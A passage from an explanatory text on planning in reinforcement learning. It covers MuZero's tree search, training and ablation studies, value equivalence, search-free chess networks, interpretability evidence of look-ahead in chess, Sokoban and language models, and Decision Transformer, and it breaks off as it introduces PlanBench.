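MuZero still gets the legal moves for the current position from the real game. Further ahead, its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. In practice, the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games, and it learns to keep predicting the same result after the game ends.

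### One pass of the search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of imagined futures. Each pass, called a simulation, starts at the current state and adds one new state to the tree. For every action a at every state in the tree, the program stores the prior probability P(a), the number of visits N(a) and the average value Q(a) of the passes that took that action.

A pass has three stages. In selection, the program moves down the tree from the current state, always taking the action with the highest score:

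```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))
```

N is the total number of visits to all actions at that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows to only about 1.29 after 800 visits. The first term is higher for actions that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for actions with a high prior probability and few visits.

Expansion begins when selection reaches an action that no pass has tried. The program calls g once to get the new hidden state and f once to get that state's prior and value. In backup, it uses that value and any rewards along the path to update the average for each action on the path.

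For example, suppose a search has made 16 passes from a state with three actions. Values lie between 0 and 1, and there are no rewards before the end of the game. Since √16 is 4 and c is 1.25, the bonus is 5 × P(a) / (1 + N(a)).

| Action | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

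The next pass takes B and continues down the tree by the same formula until it reaches an untried action. If f gives the new state a value of 0.80, the average for B rises to (4 × 0.50 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.56. If the three averages then stayed the same, after 50 passes A would have 20 visits, B 29 and C 1, so B would have the most visits even though the prior favoured A by two to one. MuZero converts the visit counts into probabilities of 40, 58 and 2 per cent and draws its move from them.

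Each pass calls g and f at most once, so 50 passes take about 50 calls to each. MuZero made 800 passes per move in board games and 50 per decision in Atari. An empty Go board has 361 points, so checking every pair of opening moves would take about 130,000 calls. MuZero needs only 800 passes because its policy prior narrows the search and its value function shortens it.

### How search trains the network

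Both of those shortcuts come from training, and the training depends on search. The program plays a great many games, searching before every move, and stores them. It then takes a position from a stored game, applies h, and runs g on the next five actions from that game. At each step k it compares three predictions with what actually happened:

```
loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c × (squared weights)
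      k=0..5
```

The last term keeps the network's weights small, and its c is a different constant from the one in the search formula. The reward target is the reward the game gave. The value target is the final result in board games, while in Atari it is the rewards over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of everything after that. The policy target is the set of visit probabilities from the search.

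In the three-action example, the network initially gave the actions 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and training would push it towards 40, 58 and 2. The next search from a similar position then starts roughly where the last one finished and can improve on that result. Over millions of positions, the network learns to produce in one step the result of a many-step search.

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained h, g and f together, partly to predict the outcome of planning, so they never added a planner to a finished world model. They also used most of their hardware to generate games by self-play. For each board game, they used 16 of Google's AI chips to update the network and 1,000 for self-play, with a search of 800 passes before every move. For each Atari game, they used 8 chips for updates and 32 for self-play. The largest Atari runs covered 20 billion frames per game. If the program searched on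 every fourth frame in training, as it did in testing, that comes to 5 billion searches and about 250 billion passes for a single game.

### Value equivalence

MuZero's loss trains the model to predict rewards, values and policies, not the next board position or image. The hidden state doesn't have to match the state of the game in any way a person could read, as long as those predictions are right. Most of the thousands of pixels on an Atari screen have no bearing on the score, so leaving them out saves a lot of work.

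Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact definition. Let π be a policy, and let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v is the expected reward for the next action plus the expected value of the state it leads to, with γ as the discount on the future:

```
T v(s) = E[ r + γ v(s') ]     where π chooses the action in s
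```

Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions if they produce the same update in every state for every policy and function in the set.

A model can meet this standard and still be wrong about what happens. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and that X is worth 10 and Y is worth 0. If a model always predicts a third state, Z, which is worth 5, its prediction is wrong every time. But 5 is the correct average, so a planner that only needs the value of the action will plan just as well with this model. If the goal then changes so that X is worth 0, Y is worth 8 and Z is worth 1, the model gives the action a value of 1 instead of the correct average of 4.

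Grimm and colleagues proved that the more policies and functions a model must give the right updates for, the fewer models qualify, until only a perfect description of the world is left. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, specifying all the transition probabilities takes 39,600 independent numbers. Their formula implies that requiring the right updates for four suitably different policies and ten independent functions leaves at most 36,000 of those numbers free, and that requiring them for a hundred independent functions leaves none. They also showed that when no model of a given kind can describe the world fully, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong values even though another of the same kind would give the right ones.

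Value equivalence reduces what the model must capture by tying it to one task. MuZero's success shows that a model trained for planning can be good for planning. It is weaker evidence that a model trained only to predict would be, such as a network that has learned from video what usually happens next.

### The results and the case for cheap planning

In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 per cent and a human tester's score is 100. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, compared with 1,921 for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without a model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. A version that re-ran its search on old games to get more out of each one reached a median of 731 per cent with a hundredth of the experience.

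Three findings support the view that planning was the easy part. First, the search takes very little code. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives all of it in 26 lines of pseudocode. Second, the learned model was good enough to replace the rules of Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues let the trained program search for up to ten seconds instead of the tenth of a second used in training, it kept improving and continued to match AlphaZero, which searched using the real rules. Third, MuZero played Atari well with a single pass, which amounts to following the policy prior. Its scores rose slightly up to about 100 passes and then levelled off.

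That last finding can also count against the claim. If the program plays well without searching, its skill must be in the policy, and the policy learned that skill from billions of earlier searches. In a test on Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network and the amount of training the same but replaced search with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly from experience. The program learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. With search, even six passes per move in training, fewer than the game's eight actions, were enough for the program to learn an effective policy, although more passes gave much better results.

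### What happens without the search

Hamrick and colleagues, also at DeepMind, measured how much each use of search contributes. MuZero uses search to compute the targets for its policy, to choose moves while it gathers training data, and to choose moves during testing. They switched these uses off in different combinations on eight tasks. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program scores 100.

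The baseline looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and always acted directly from the policy prior, and its median score was 46.7. Using deep search to compute the targets raised the median to 68.5, while using it only to gather data raised it to 66.7. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3, and searching at test time as well added the remaining ten points. Search during training therefore accounted for about 44 of the 53 points between the baseline and the full program.

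The medians hide large differences between the tasks. None of the programs in this table searched at test time.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing a double pendulum upright) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Cheetah (make a simulated animal run) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Humanoid (make a simulated body stand) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
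| Hero (Atari) | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman (a simplified Ms. Pacman) | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |

In Acrobot and Go, search was clearly still necessary after the policy had been trained. The full program won 72 per cent of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur, but only 40 per cent without search at test time. In Sokoban, removing search raised the share of puzzles the program failed to solve from 3 to 15 per cent, even though its score of 88.1 sounds close to full strength.

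Search mattered in training, but it did not have to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to two steps, the policies were still reasonably strong, even in Go and Sokoban. Deeper trees helped in those two tasks and in Ms. Pacman and Acrobot, made no measurable difference in three others, and hurt in Minipacman. One possible explanation is that the value function already accounts for later rewards. Hamrick and colleagues suspect instead that many popular test environments don't demand much reasoning.

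### Giving the planner a perfect model

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator in fully trained programs on seven of the tasks, leaving out Go. They let the search run for up to 625 passes, and the median gain over the normal program was about 2 points. If prediction were the main obstacle, the gain should have been much larger.

Ms. Pacman was an exception, since its score more than doubled at 625 passes. But part of that gain came from information that the simulator gave the planner and a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts stop being edible. With the learned model, the median score at 625 passes was 4.7 points lower than with the normal search, possibly because errors accumulated over longer rollouts.

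The small gain from a perfect model has two possible explanations. The programs may have been so close to the best possible performance that no planner could add much, which is plausible for tasks such as Cheetah. Or the policy prior and value function may have been the weak parts, which a better model could not make up for.

Two further experiments favour the second explanation, at least for unfamiliar situations. In one, Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy prior and examines every action at one depth before going deeper. The program then chose the action that led to the highest value found. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five passes are enough to check the result of each and choose the best. A program that did this played far worse than one that just followed the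 policy prior.

The true simulator predicted all five results correctly, so the error must come from the value function. It had learned from games in which the program played sensibly, so it was unreliable in states that follow a move the program would never make. Picking the maximum makes this worse, because if four values are about right and the fifth is much too high, the planner always picks the fifth. The planner in the four-block example exploited its model's mistake about lifting covered blocks, whereas this planner has a perfect model and exploits mistakes in the values.

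In the other experiment, they trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 passes, after which performance dropped sharply. Search with the true simulator helped more, especially for programs trained on few mazes. But the improvement levelled off far below the score of a program trained directly on the new mazes, and by 3,125 passes performance was falling. Even with perfect predictions and plenty of computing time, the planner still needed a policy and a value function suited to the new mazes.

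### Searching without the policy prior

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero many times on three tasks with no randomness: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft safely) and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real environment gave.

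MuZero's predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with the number of steps, even when the actions came from its own policy, which had produced all the training data. The errors also grew as the actions became less likely under that policy. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, a model saved early in training made large errors about the better policies that MuZero learned later. This limits planning, because a planner can only find a better policy if the model predicts that it is better.

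In theory, planning is certain to find the best policy if the model is value equivalent for every deterministic policy, meaning that it gives the correct value for each one. But MuZero's training tests the model only on policies MuZero has followed, and Jinke He and colleagues concluded that the model is not truly value equivalent even for those.

They then ran the search without the trained policy or value function, giving every action the same prior probability and estimating the value of new states by random rollouts inside the model. In Cart Pole this worked to some extent, though much less well than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. With the policy prior restored, planning improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from planning with the true rules. In Breakout, planning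 with the learned model never did better than the prior.

He et al. infer that MuZero's prior both saves time and keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the model's errors were smaller along the paths explored with the prior than along those explored without it.

The two studies seem to disagree about the value of a perfect model, which added about 2 points in one and a great deal in the other. This is probably because Hamrick and colleagues kept the trained value function, which takes over after a few steps, so the planner relies less on the model, while He and colleagues removed it, so the model had to be right for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander. The second test is closer to having only a predictor, and it is also harsher than anything in MuZero's normal use.

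Both studies cover few tasks. Hamrick and colleagues trained each program on a single task, and most of their tasks are deterministic and let the player see everything relevant. They also compared programs after a large, fixed amount of training, so their results provide little evidence on whether planning helps a program learn from limited experience. Jinke He and colleagues used only three deterministic environments, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to models with additional training objectives.

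One such objective has the model reconstruct what the player sees. When Hamrick and colleagues added it on five of their tasks, the model became slightly more accurate, but the contributions of search stayed much the same. In Acrobot, however, the program that used search only for its targets could not score without the objective.

He and colleagues also suggest that the model may help MuZero mainly by improving the network's internal description of the game, and less by supporting search. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) supports this with evidence that a learned model can be useful on Atari games with hardly any planning. Its program learns a model like MuZero's but looks only one step ahead, and only during training. When it plays, it acts directly from its policy network. It matched MuZero's score on the 57 Atari games while running about as fast as programs with no model.

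### Why the search survives an inaccurate model

These tests suggest that MuZero's model is unreliable, but they don't explain why it plays Go so well. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures. In the board games, the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurred after twenty. In the Atari games, they deteriorated sooner, especially for small moving objects such as the ball.

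The search tolerated these errors partly because it averages predicted values. In Go, some predictions were too high and others too low, so an average over 15 or 30 imagined steps was far more accurate than a single prediction. Breadth-first search lacks this protection because it takes the maximum. Guei and colleagues also found that the Gomoku trees contained many impossible positions, including games that continued after one side had won. This did little harm because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end.

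Averaging cannot remove errors that are all in the same direction. More passes made the program stronger in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, which it already played perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, thousands of passes made it weaker. Extra computation at test time therefore helps only up to a point, which depends on the model's accuracy and came early in these two games.

### Chance, robots and time limits

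MuZero's original model is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always lead to the same next hidden state. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, a deterministic model can still give correct one-step values in an environment with randomness, as the imaginary state Z does in the earlier example. It also proves that when the model itself is random, MuZero's training loss does not always recover the correct model and values.

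In the same example, the real action leads to X, worth 10, or Y, worth 0, with equal probability. A model with the right probabilities draws its own sample, which matches the real outcome half the time and is off by 10 the other half, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts Z is off by 5 every time, for an average squared error of 25, so minimizing the loss favors this false model over the true one.

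Training the value function with this loss causes another problem, even if the model is perfect. Whenever the model samples X but the real game goes to Y, training pulls the value of X towards what happened after Y. Both values end up near 5, so a planner can no longer distinguish the good state from the bad one.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing several samples and subtracting their variance, and they recommend training the value function separately. On seven difficult simulated control tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for a humanoid but made less difference for a dog. In the dog tasks, random models did better than deterministic ones even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues note that random models can make it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors. A good model for planning may need to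 represent uncertainty that would not improve its score on an ordinary prediction test.

*OptionZero* (2025) extends the planner with learned options, sequences of several actions that the search can treat as a single step. *WorldPlanner* (2025) applies tree search to a real robot using a learned visual model. It also required training a reward model and an action prior before the search could run.

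Search still takes time at each decision. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists repeated simulation among MuZero's main limitations, along with model errors that can bias long searches. The delay matters most when the environment keeps changing during the search. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) studies AlphaZero-style search in real-time environments, where extra passes improve the chosen action but also delay it. Its solution is to train another policy that only decides how long to search.

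## Networks that choose actions without explicit search

MuZero's search takes time at every decision, but after training the program often plays nearly as well without it. Some systems choose every move with a trained policy alone. Running them takes little computation, so the main question is whether planning no longer needs computation or whether that computation was done during training.

### Chess without search

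In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to play chess. Amortising planning means doing the computation once, in training, and reusing the result in every later decision. They extracted about 530 million positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine of the time, then ran for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after it. Producing these 15.3 billion estimates, which served as training labels, took the equivalent of about 24 years (8,864 days) on one machine.

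The largest network has 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it predicts which of 128 equal bands between 0 and 100 per cent contains Stockfish's estimate. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on each legal move (usually about 30) and plays the one with the highest predicted value. Memorising positions cannot explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data.

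Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent against them. In fast games on Lichess, the network reached 2,895 against humans but 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the higher figure grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings are well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

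A tournament between programs allows a fairer comparison. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

| Program | Search at each move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | none | 2,299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy network only | none | 2,292 | 88.6 |
| Leela, value network only | none | 2,418 | 95.9 |
| Leela, complete | 400 passes | 2,858 | 99.6 |
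| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8 |

The transformer is rated 412 points below the engine that labelled its training data, so by the Elo formula it would score about 9 per cent against that engine. Labelling the 530 million positions took as much search as choosing a move in each of them would have, so the network saves search only after it has played about 13 million games, at 40 moves a game. Ruoss and colleagues also describe the network as too slow to be practical and expect that it would do badly in tournaments with limited computing power.

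Puzzle performance depended on how much of Stockfish's search the labels recorded. A small network trained only to copy Stockfish's best move solved 65.7 per cent of a set of puzzles, while a network of the same size that learned the value of every move solved 83.3 per cent. Further tests suggested that most of the difference came from the number of labels, since a position has one best move but about 30 move values.

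The network also has trouble finishing games. It receives only the current position, not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a move would draw the game by producing the same position for a third time. In a won position, many moves have a predicted value close to 100 per cent, whether they force checkmate in three moves or in five. The network may therefore start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move and never complete either.

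Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by calling Stockfish. If the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The program therefore earned its 2,895 rating with help from Stockfish's search in positions it was already winning.

### Adding search to a trained network

Search and training can both improve the same player, and current engines use both. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a study of chess training on limited hardware, one network had a rating of 1,658 when it played directly from its policy and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Those searches took less than five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The last tenfold increase in search added 137 points, much less than earlier tenfold increases.

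Better networks have not made search unnecessary. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer suited to the geometry of the chessboard. It added more than 100 points to the chess engine Leela's strength with search, and Leela beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments using the new network and search together.

Miłosz and colleagues point out that learning to imitate a searching player differs from learning to play without search. Leela's policy network, like MuZero's, learns from a search's visit counts, which are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. Its training games also come from a stronger player that searches, so when the network plays without search, it reaches different kinds of positions from those it trained on.

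They tried to correct this by letting the network play against itself without search and rewarding it for the results. After about 2,000 training steps, its score on a large set of puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. A copy trained on puzzles alone became the best puzzle solver in the study but lost roughly 260 Elo points. The version trained through self-play still started from a network that had learned from search.

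### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays chess without an external search could still do something like planning internally, or it could rely on many rules of thumb, such as that attacking two pieces at once is generally useful. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for internal planning in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and stores a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

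In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers it stores for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though that move doesn't involve h4. Researchers tested this with activation patching. They changed the position slightly so that the knight move was no longer best, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original position.

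Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing the tenth-layer numbers for the destination of the player's move after next, which is h4 in the example, had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct move from 50 to 13 per cent. Even the most important of the unrelated squares had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

Two other tests gave similar results. One component of the network often passes information from the later move's destination square to the earlier move's, such as from h4 to g6. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the later move with 92 per cent accuracy,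 compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

These experiments show that information about a future move helps determine the present one, but not how the network finds that future move or whether it compares several options. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results may not apply to ordinary positions.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead to the fifth move and weaker signs to the seventh, counting both players' moves. In positions with two promising lines of play, disturbing the squares used by one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network considers alternatives, though the effects varied widely between types of position.

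A network's internal look-ahead can also find the right move even when the network doesn't play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the numbers in each of Leela's layers into move probabilities. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move the highest probability but the final output did not. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working, but later layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

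When run on these positions, the search that produces Leela's training data devoted an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move. The network would therefore have learned the right answer if these positions had come up in training, but its general bias towards safety was wrong here. An engine that searches can correct such an error during the game, but it needs more computation.

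Leela's look-ahead took search computation to produce, since the network learned from games that an earlier version played with tree search. Its look-ahead is evidence that training can compress some of a search into a network, but not that a network would learn to look ahead without search in its training data.

### Sokoban networks that learned from rewards

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning alone, without a world model, a search or a stronger player to imitate. The network received points for pushing boxes onto targets and for finishing a level. It is recurrent, so it carries its internal state forward from step to step, and it applies the same layers three times before each action.

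After a billion steps of practice on levels with four boxes, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for a competing design with built-in rollouts. The network's success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven boxes. Guez and colleagues also gave it more time to compute by making it wait for up to ten steps before its first move. It then solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty, an improvement that a fixed set of reflexes would not show.

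A larger version of the network solved 80 per cent of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small trained network solved 94 per cent but took ten hours. Training had greatly reduced the computation needed to solve most levels, but a planner with more time could still solve some that the network could not.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of a network of this type. For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the network had to wait before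 acting.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues designed levels that it could solve by a short route, which it normally took, or a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network took the long walking route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

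*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the mechanism in a network that plays Sokoban. Some of the network's weights encode how each action changes a position on the grid, so they form part of a world model. These weights extend a planned path one square at a time. When the path reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, which lets another path develop.

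Training produced parts of a world model and a planner, though the builders wrote neither. The networks took little work to build but hundreds of millions of steps or more to train. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), extra waiting time began to help within the first 70 million steps. With further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time for those. Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well because each move affects only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general network would learn to plan in a general environment.

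### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models come closer to passive prediction than Sokoban networks do. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found evidence that its model Claude plans when it writes rhyming verse. They had expected it to write word by word, without much forethought until the end of the line.

In one example, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it". Patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active in the network before Claude wrote the first word of the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead, and when they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a different line ending in "green". In a sample of 25 poems, adding the pattern for a word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

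The experiment shows that the planned word can shape the words before it as well as the ending. But the researchers found such patterns in only about half the poems they studied. Either Claude doesn't always plan its rhymes or their method missed some of the plans.

Later studies disagree about how common this kind of planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planning in all 23 models it tested. For example, pushing a model towards a particular noun as its answer changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" beforehand. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found a weaker effect in couplets written by Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, changing the internal pattern for the rhyme changed the last word. But when the researchers kept the new words in the middle of the line and stopped changing the pattern, the models often went back to the original rhyme, so those words had done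 little to prepare for the new one.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in three families of models. But replacing those activations affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models took the rhyme from the last word of the previous line when they generated the rhyming word. Reading a plan from a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

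The rhyme planning found in language models is the best evidence so far that some planning comes with prediction and needs no extra computation. Nobody trained these models on the results of a search for rhymes, though the people who wrote the poems in their training data had often planned their own. The plans also cover one line at most, and many rhymes will work, whereas a chess combination may have only one winning move at each step.

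### Asking a predictor what a successful agent would do

A predictor can also help choose actions if its user asks the right question. Instead of asking what a typical person would do next, the user asks what someone would do next given that they go on to succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives the answer:

```
p(action | situation, success)
      ∝  p(action | situation) × p(success | situation, action)
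```

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. The first factor is how often people take the action, and the second is how often they succeed after taking it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a version of this rule for a numerical return, the total reward an agent collects.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people choose action A and succeed 1 per cent of the time, while 10 per cent choose action B and succeed 20 per cent of the time. Multiplying each action's share by its success rate gives 0.009 for A and 0.020 for B. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.31 and 0.69, the shares of successful people who chose A and B. An agent that picks its action with these probabilities, and otherwise does as well as the people in the data, succeeds 14 per cent of the time, up from 2.9 per cent, and would succeed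 20 per cent of the time if it always chose B.

The formula for this planner fits on one line, but its second factor is a value function. In chess, that factor is the probability of winning after a given move. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish for the equivalent of 24 years to estimate such probabilities. The probability also depends on how the people in the data play afterwards. A sacrifice that wins only with perfect follow-up will have a poor record among amateurs, so the formula will give it a lower score.

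Someone who cannot estimate the second factor can still sample from the predictor and keep only the attempts that succeed. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the first success takes 10,000 attempts on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 attempts will all fail. A 99 per cent chance of at least one success requires about 46,000 attempts. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise success.

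Checking each step as it is sampled can save most of the sampling. Suppose an attempt has four steps, each with an independent 1 in 10 chance of being right, so the whole attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a checker can recognise a correct step immediately, the sampler can repeat each step until it is right and needs only about 40 tries in total. The checker then acts as a value function, and the procedure is a form of search.

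Training a network to choose actions directly avoids explicit search but requires a lot of data. If 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds, 10 million recorded attempts contain only about 1,000 successes to learn from.

### Decision Transformer

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a method for learning from recorded behaviour. Each recording becomes a repeating sequence of the reward still to come (the return-to-go), the state and the action. The return-to-go is known at every step because the recordings are complete. A transformer then learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence.

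The user gives the Decision Transformer a target return, meaning the total reward they want. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 4, the program lowers the target to 6 for the remaining steps. The network chooses each action without search. Chen and colleagues (2021) reported that, on Atari games and several other tasks, it matched or beat the best methods of the time for learning from recorded data without a world model. *RvS* (2021) describes a broader family of such methods, in which the target can be a goal to reach or an average reward instead of a total.

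The method can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while another always returns 5. If a user asks for a return of 10, the formula gives the safe action a probability of zero, because it never returns 10. The network therefore chooses the gamble every time and gets an average return of 1 instead of 5.

Everyone in the data who earned 10 did gamble, so the predictor is correct, but it is a mistake to treat their luck as a result of their choice. The user would have got a better answer by asking for a return of at least 5. If the data contain both actions equally often, the formula then gives the safe action a probability of 91 per cent.

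*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling example to show that such methods fail even with unlimited data. The chosen actions can be arbitrarily bad. A method asked for a return of 10 would still choose the gamble above if losing it cost 1,000. The paper proves that these methods can reliably achieve only goals that don't depend on chance. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) proves a guarantee for nearly deterministic worlds, provided the data include the requested return.

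*You Can't Count on Luck* proposes fixing this by conditioning on something chance cannot change. In the example, the designer could label every gamble with its average return of 1, regardless of what it paid, and every safe action with 5. A request for 5 then selects the safe action, and no action in the data is labeled 10. But someone first has to separate the effects of luck from those of choice in the recordings and estimate the averages.

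Even in a world without chance, the method has trouble combining parts of different recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this problem, known as trajectory stitching, as the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Suppose the data contain three runs:

- from S through M to an end worth 0
- from S through N to an end worth 3
- from T through M to an end worth 10

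An agent at S could earn 10 by going to M and then continuing as the third run did. But no recorded run from S earned more than 3, and the one that earned 3 went through N. The network therefore sends the agent to N when asked for 3, but it has never seen a request for 10 from S. A method that estimates the value of each state can learn from the third run that M leads to 10, and so choose M from S.

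The textbook lists several variants that address stitching, including QDT, which uses learned values to correct the returns in the recordings. *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return of an action. A critic that averaged the recorded results would rate M at 5 and N at 3, and the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 5, so it would rate the better choice higher in both examples. But a critic is a value function, and Chen and colleagues designed Decision Transformer to work without one.

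## PlanBench and language models that answer directly

Decision Transformer learns a task from recordings of that task. A large language model can attempt a task it was never trained on, because a user can write the rules into the prompt. The prompt then contains an exact world model in plain English, and the language model only has to find a plan. Until late 2024, most language models wrote the plan without first reasoning at length, and they often failed at tasks that most people can do.

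### What PlanBench asks

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), from a group at Arizona State University, is the best-known test of this ability. It turns standard planning domains into questions in English. Some questions ask for a plan, or for an optimal one. Others test simpler skills, such as checking a given plan or predicting the state that a sequence of actions leads to. The most widely used part is a fixed set of 600 Blocksworld tasks, each with three to five blocks and needing 2 to 16 actions.

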